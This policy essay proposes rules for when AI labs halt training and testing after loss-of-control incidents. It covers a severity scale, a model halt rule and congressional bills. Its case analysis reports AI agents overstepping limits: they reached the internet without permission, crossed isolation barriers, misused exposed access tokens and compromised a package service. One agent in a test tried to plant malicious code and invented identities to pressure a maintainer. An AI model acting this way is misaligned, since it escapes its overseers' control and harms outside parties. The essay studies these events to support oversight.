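*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a report by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, includes a severity scale that could serve as a trigger for stopping. The report lists seven warning behaviors: scheming, deception, manipulation, resisting shutdown or correction, acquiring resources without authorization, pursuing a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradually drifting away from safe behavior. The scale ranks situations by how often these behaviors appear, where they appear, and in what combination.

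| Level | Name | What qualifies, in short |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | None of the behaviors, even in research |
| 1 | Low | The behaviors appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behavior |
| 3 | High | A consistent pattern across real incidents, or two or more behaviors in the same system |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviors in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
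| 5 | Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and people suffer harm on a large scale |

The scale is meant to help governments and companies judge the overall danger, and it works less well as a trigger for stopping work. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied it to the summer's incidents. It found two of the seven behaviors in OpenAI's case and three in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. A literal reading of the scale would put those cases at Levels 3 and 4. The think tank rated all the incidents Level 2, reasoning that they had moved from tests into real systems and had one behavior in common.

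Both readings are defensible, so a lab that had promised to halt at Level 3 could have chosen the reading that let it continue. Until the breach, OpenAI's staff had seen problems almost entirely in training and testing, which is Level 1. The Institute for Security and Technology itself warns that by Level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use.

The individual behaviors make better triggers than the levels. For example, staff can detect unauthorized resource acquisition from unexpected network connections or unusual permission requests. The levels could still help a lab decide how much work to stop. A Level 1 event might halt the runs involved, and a Level 2 event might halt all testing of the model.

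A lab also has to decide whether failed attempts should trigger a halt. On May 8, an agent working on a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet through OpenAI's package service and failed. Halting many runs over every such attempt would be hard to sustain. A reasonable compromise is to end only the run involved when an attempt fails, and to halt many runs when one succeeds.

### How much to stop, and who decides

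The rule should set the scope of a halt in advance, because anyone choosing it during an emergency will be tempted to choose the smallest one. A sensible minimum is every run of the model involved, plus every run that shares the service the model misused. This can stop a lot of work. Many of OpenAI's research jobs used the same package service with the same login, so a halt in June would have reached projects that had nothing to do with hacking. A lab can limit the disruption by giving its riskiest tests their own services, which also improves security.

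A lab can also plan for interruptions. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for how labs might stop together, relays advice that labs should line up other projects for idle computers and avoid promising release dates.

Some versions of the halted work may be safe enough to resume early. After the breach, OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Tests with those protections could restart first. But before labs release a model, they need results from unprotected tests to learn the worst it can do.

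Whether work stops or continues by default matters most when people are unsure or asleep. Nolan described OpenAI's 30-minute rule as an automatic pause, but in August OpenAI was still building software to end a test when nobody answers the page. Even under its September guidelines, someone could acknowledge an alert and let the work continue. Under a stronger default, work would stop unless a named person signed off on continuing. The signature would show who made the decision and on what evidence, though it wouldn't guarantee a better one. OpenAI has never said who gave the June 27 advice or what evidence it was based on.

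The person on call needs a deputy, authority that doesn't depend on the head of the project, and a switch that works. On July 19, agents kept operating for five and a half hours after the alert. Four days later, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), but having that ability doesn't oblige anyone to use it.

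### Restarts, disclosure and penalties

The team waiting for its results shouldn't decide whether the repair is good enough. Reviewers from elsewhere in the company can work quickly, but they have the same employer as that team. Outside evaluators are more independent, but they need time to learn the systems and may depend on the lab to invite them back.

Whoever reviews the repair needs a long, hostile test rather than a quick check. A quick check of OpenAI's rebuilt package service on July 6 would have suggested that the repair had worked, because three attempts to reach the internet through it failed that day. But agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8. A more demanding test is feasible, since teams of agents that OpenAI set to look for escape routes in September found several.

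A lab should disclose both the halt and the restart, because people who hear only about the halt will assume work is still stopped. Announcing a halt immediately could alert attackers to an unrepaired flaw, so the lab might tell its outside reviewer first and the public later. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the summer's disclosures varied widely in detail and asked what a standard form should contain. For a halt, the form should state at least what stopped, what continued, who decided, and what must happen before work restarts.

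The penalty has to cost the lab more than it would save by breaking the rule. In the earlier example of a company that bears one fifth of the harm, halting left the company $30 million worse off. If F is the penalty and q is the chance that someone catches the violation, the penalty deters the company when:

q × F > $30 million

If outsiders catch half of all violations, the penalty F must exceed $60 million. Better detection therefore has the same effect as a bigger penalty. A lab could create a penalty by contract, for example by leaving a deposit with a third party, and Alaga and Schuett note that developers who break legally binding commitments might face contractual liability. In keeping with just culture, the penalty should fall on the company, not on the responder who made the wrong call.

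### A rule in one paragraph

A rule with all these parts might read:

> If a model in training or testing reaches a network, system or agent that its written permissions exclude, uses an account or power that nobody gave it, or deceives or interferes with people outside the test, the lab stops every training and test run that uses that model or the service involved. It does the same when it finds an intruder in a service that models use, unless it can show that no model was responsible. This applies wherever the test takes place. If the safety officer on call has not stopped the work within 30 minutes of the first alert or report, software stops it. Work may continue only if a named executive from outside the project signs a statement of the evidence that the event did not happen. Halted work restarts when an outside reviewer certifies that testers with equally capable models tried for three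 days to repeat the event by any route and failed. The reviewer must have seen all earlier reports about the same models and services. The lab tells the reviewer about a halt within a day, announces the halt within two weeks, and announces the restart on the day it happens. If the lab runs halted work without these signatures, it forfeits a $100 million deposit. Changes to this rule take effect after 90 days.

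The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI's own rule, and the other numbers are illustrations. With the costs above, a $100 million deposit would deter the company as long as outsiders caught more than 30 percent of violations. Deterring a real frontier lab would probably take a much larger deposit, or a penalty tied to what the lab values most, such as a delay in releasing the model.

### The rule on four dates in 2026

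| Date | Would it have halted work? | What someone had to know | How people could have evaded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Yes, once the team that saw the agents reported it | That those runs had no permission to use the internet or contact other agents | By calling the behavior a quirk of training and not reporting it |
| June 27 | Yes | Only what the responders had already found | By treating the message board as part of the test, or stopping a single run |
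| July 5 | Yes | That an intruder had taken over a service that models use | By blaming an outside hacker, or declaring the halt over once the service was rebuilt |
| July 7 | It would have blocked the restart | What colleagues had seen in May and June | By testing only the repaired route, or choosing a lenient reviewer |

A halt on May 26 would have been the most valuable and the hardest to get. Agents reached the internet that day, and OpenAI says only that a team noticed forbidden internet access around then. Permissions differed between runs, so the team would have needed a written record of what each run allowed. The message board was also easy to excuse. Agents had built it with a login OpenAI gave them, without exploiting any flaw, so a rule that covered only hacking would have missed it.

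During separate training work on May 26, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens exposed online and used them to create a repository there. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. The rule would have covered this incident only if someone had been watching, and OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone noticed at the time.

On June 27, the responders had just found that agents had crossed the barrier separating them from one another, so nobody needed new information to decide whether to halt the test. To keep it running, an executive would have had to sign a statement that agents had not crossed that barrier. A halt that day would also have come before agents first ran their own code on the package service, on June 29.

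The rule would have changed little in the first hours of July 5, because staff took the compromised service offline that day anyway. But it would have kept the tests stopped after the repair. Even if staff suspected a human intruder, the rule's second sentence would have prevented the tests from resuming until they could show that no model was involved.

On July 7, the outcome would have depended on what the reviewer knew. Reports from May and June would have given the reviewer a reason to distrust three failed attempts, but if nobody had written those reports, the reviewer would have known no more than the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. Even a well-informed reviewer might have missed the flaws that agents later used.

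This rule was written after the July incident, so it is no surprise that it fits that incident. Incidents at other labs are a somewhat fairer test. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The tests took place at a partner company. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

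The rule would cover those cases without anyone having to decide whether Claude or the configuration was to blame. But it would have done little good, because a lab can't respond to an incident until it detects it, and Anthropic didn't find the earliest one, from April, until late July.

The agents in the UK test were allowed to use the internet, so a rule that covered only forbidden connections would not have applied. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The rule therefore also covers deceiving people outside the test. The UK institute ran that test itself, so a lab would need outside testers to agree to report such events to it immediately.

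### Where the rule could fail

False alarms are the obvious drawback of a rule that requires halts. Suppose each halt costs $500,000, and a halt for a real event prevents $20 million of harm on average. The rule then breaks even at 39 false alarms for every real event, since 40 halts cost $20 million. A lab that pays the full cost of each halt but bears only one fifth of the harm saves $4 million per real event, so it would break even at 7 false alarms.

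Serious events appear to be rare enough for this to work. Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. If monitoring software also wrongly flagged 1 run in 10,000, it would have raised about 14 false alarms across all the runs, or roughly five per incident. Staff could disprove some of them within 30 minutes, before any halt. But Anthropic's count leaves out lesser violations, such as agents leaving one another notes, which might be far more common. If alarms came every day, executives would probably start to sign exceptions routinely, much as pilots get used to landing from unstable approaches. The lab should therefore publish the number of alarms and the number of exceptions its executives signed.

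A lab could also define the trigger so that it never applies. If the lab gives every run permission to use the internet, no connection breaks the rule. An outside reviewer could catch this by comparing the permissions with what each task needs. The 90-day delay is meant to stop a lab from loosening the rule just before having to follow it, as Anthropic did with its security standard in May 2025. Neither protection is complete, because a lab can still write loose permissions a few months before it needs them.

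Drills would show whether people follow the rule. OpenAI is adding automated checks that regularly test its technical controls. A lab could similarly test its staff by staging a breach and timing how long work takes to stop. In 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises about loss of control at an imaginary frontier lab. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

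The objection about staff is harder to answer. If reporting a problem stops a hundred colleagues' work, some people won't report it, as critics feared at Los Alamos. Software can raise many of the alarms, which takes the blame off individuals, and a halt that ends in hours causes less resentment than one that lasts for months. A lab could check whether staff are withholding reports by applying the hospital study's method to its own logs. If staff reported a smaller share of violations after the lab adopted the rule, the rule would be discouraging reports.

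### When rivals carry on

Executives worry most about competitors. Axios called their position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose there are two labs, and halting costs each $50 million, while carrying on exposes each to an expected loss of $70 million from a breach. A lab that halts alone also loses $60 million of business to the other, which brings its total loss to $110 million. Each lab therefore has a reason to carry on, even though both would lose less if both halted.

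| | Rival halts | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Lab halts | Lab loses $50 million | Lab loses $110 million |
| Lab carries on | Lab loses $10 million | Lab loses $70 million |

Each lab loses less by carrying on, whether or not its rival halts. Both therefore carry on and lose $70 million each, although they would have lost $50 million each if both had halted. An agreement that both could trust would solve the problem.

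The dilemma disappears if a lab that halts alone loses little business. In this example, if the loss is below $20 million, the lab does better by halting, whether or not its rival does. Halting for a few days after a breach may well keep the loss below that amount, but halting for several months probably won't.

An agreement also can't help if most of the harm falls on outsiders. If each lab expected to lose only $20 million from a breach, both would rather carry on together than stop together, so they would have no reason to agree to stop unless law or liability gave them one.

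Alaga and Schuett described how labs could stop together. A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities would pause work on that model and similar ones, then notify the other labs, directly or through a third party such as a shared auditor. The other labs would pause related work too. During the pause, the first lab would contain and study the model, and all the labs would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The pause would cover development, release, access to similar models already in use, and the publication of related research.

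"Coordinated Pausing" describes four versions of a scheme for pausing AI development. In the weakest, labs pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests every lab's models, and all the labs pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

The proposal leaves out the hardest definitions, including how dangerous a model must be and which other models count as similar. It also starts from test results rather than breaches. After a breach, a smaller step would make sense. When one lab halts, the others would search their own logs for the same behavior and suspend similar tests until they finish. Anthropic's review shows that such a search can find real incidents.

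Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back a product may look like a cartel. A July 2026 bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, could help by letting companies share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). One industry supporter quoted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) listed loss of control among the risks the bill covers, but it's unclear whether a joint pause would count as a response to a security threat.

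Many people at the labs want coordination. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement within hours.

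The statement is more cautious than its title might suggest. The text, which thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set the pace together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It doesn't call for a pause, say what should trigger one, or commit anyone to stop once the tools exist. It matters mainly because lab leaders have publicly accepted that they might need to slow down, which makes it harder for them to call the idea unthinkable later.

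One bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, responds directly to the statement. It would have a federal center track how far AI systems can develop their own successors, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. That would give the government better information but no power to halt anything. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to coordinate among themselves. In their letter, on the New York State Assembly website (2026), they called coordinated pacing probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

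### Three proposals in Congress

Three broader proposals would let the federal government stop some work itself. None was law on December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison by the news site Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Status | What the government could stop | Main limit |
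|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, since revised | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced in the Senate on December 3 | Dangerous models, and the release of any advanced model it had not approved | The approval requirement applies at release |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published November 19, now a discussion draft | Dangerous models in an emergency, and growth in capabilities that it judged too fast | Most measures would start after 18 months |

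The FRONTIER Act changed considerably after July. The first version, from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, would have set uniform national rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor of the first version, later produced the revised one. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

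Democratic Senator Adam Schiff's announcement, reproduced by Targeted News Service, presented the MONITOR Act as part of a "major AI safety package". The act would keep an advanced model unreleased until the government approved it, a default that the other two lack.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to dealing with a breach. It would give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, and impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without being told to, according to Transformer. This liability would make labs bear a larger share of the harm, which an agreement between labs can't do.

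OpenAI's July tests show how much the effect of these proposals would depend on their details. The research model that drove the attack was never meant for release, so a requirement for release approval would not have applied. The government could not have used emergency powers until someone told it there was an emergency, and OpenAI itself didn't know about the breach for a week. Evaluators inside the company might have learned about the message board in May or June, but only if staff had told them or they had seen the logs. None of the three proposals is known to include an automatic halt after a breach.

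These bills will also lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Even if the next Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, most of the act's measures would not begin until around the middle of 2028.

### What a lab could adopt now

Without anyone's permission, a lab can choose what triggers a stop, define which work the stop covers, make stopping the default, and keep someone on call who is able to halt work. It can also hire an outside reviewer and publish its halts and restarts. OpenAI has already adopted some of these measures, including automatic stops when a model in training reaches the internet.

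A lab can also give its rule some legal force by including it in the safety framework that California law requires it to follow. The fine for a violation is too small to deter a frontier lab by itself, but an official finding that a lab had broken its own rule could hurt it more, especially before it lists on the stock market.

A lab can also leave a deposit, but it could decline to renew the arrangement when the contract ends. Only a law could keep a penalty in place against the lab's wishes or guarantee a reviewer's access after a dispute. If a halt would last long enough for the lab to lose its position, the lab would need rivals who had agreed to stop too, or a government that could make them.
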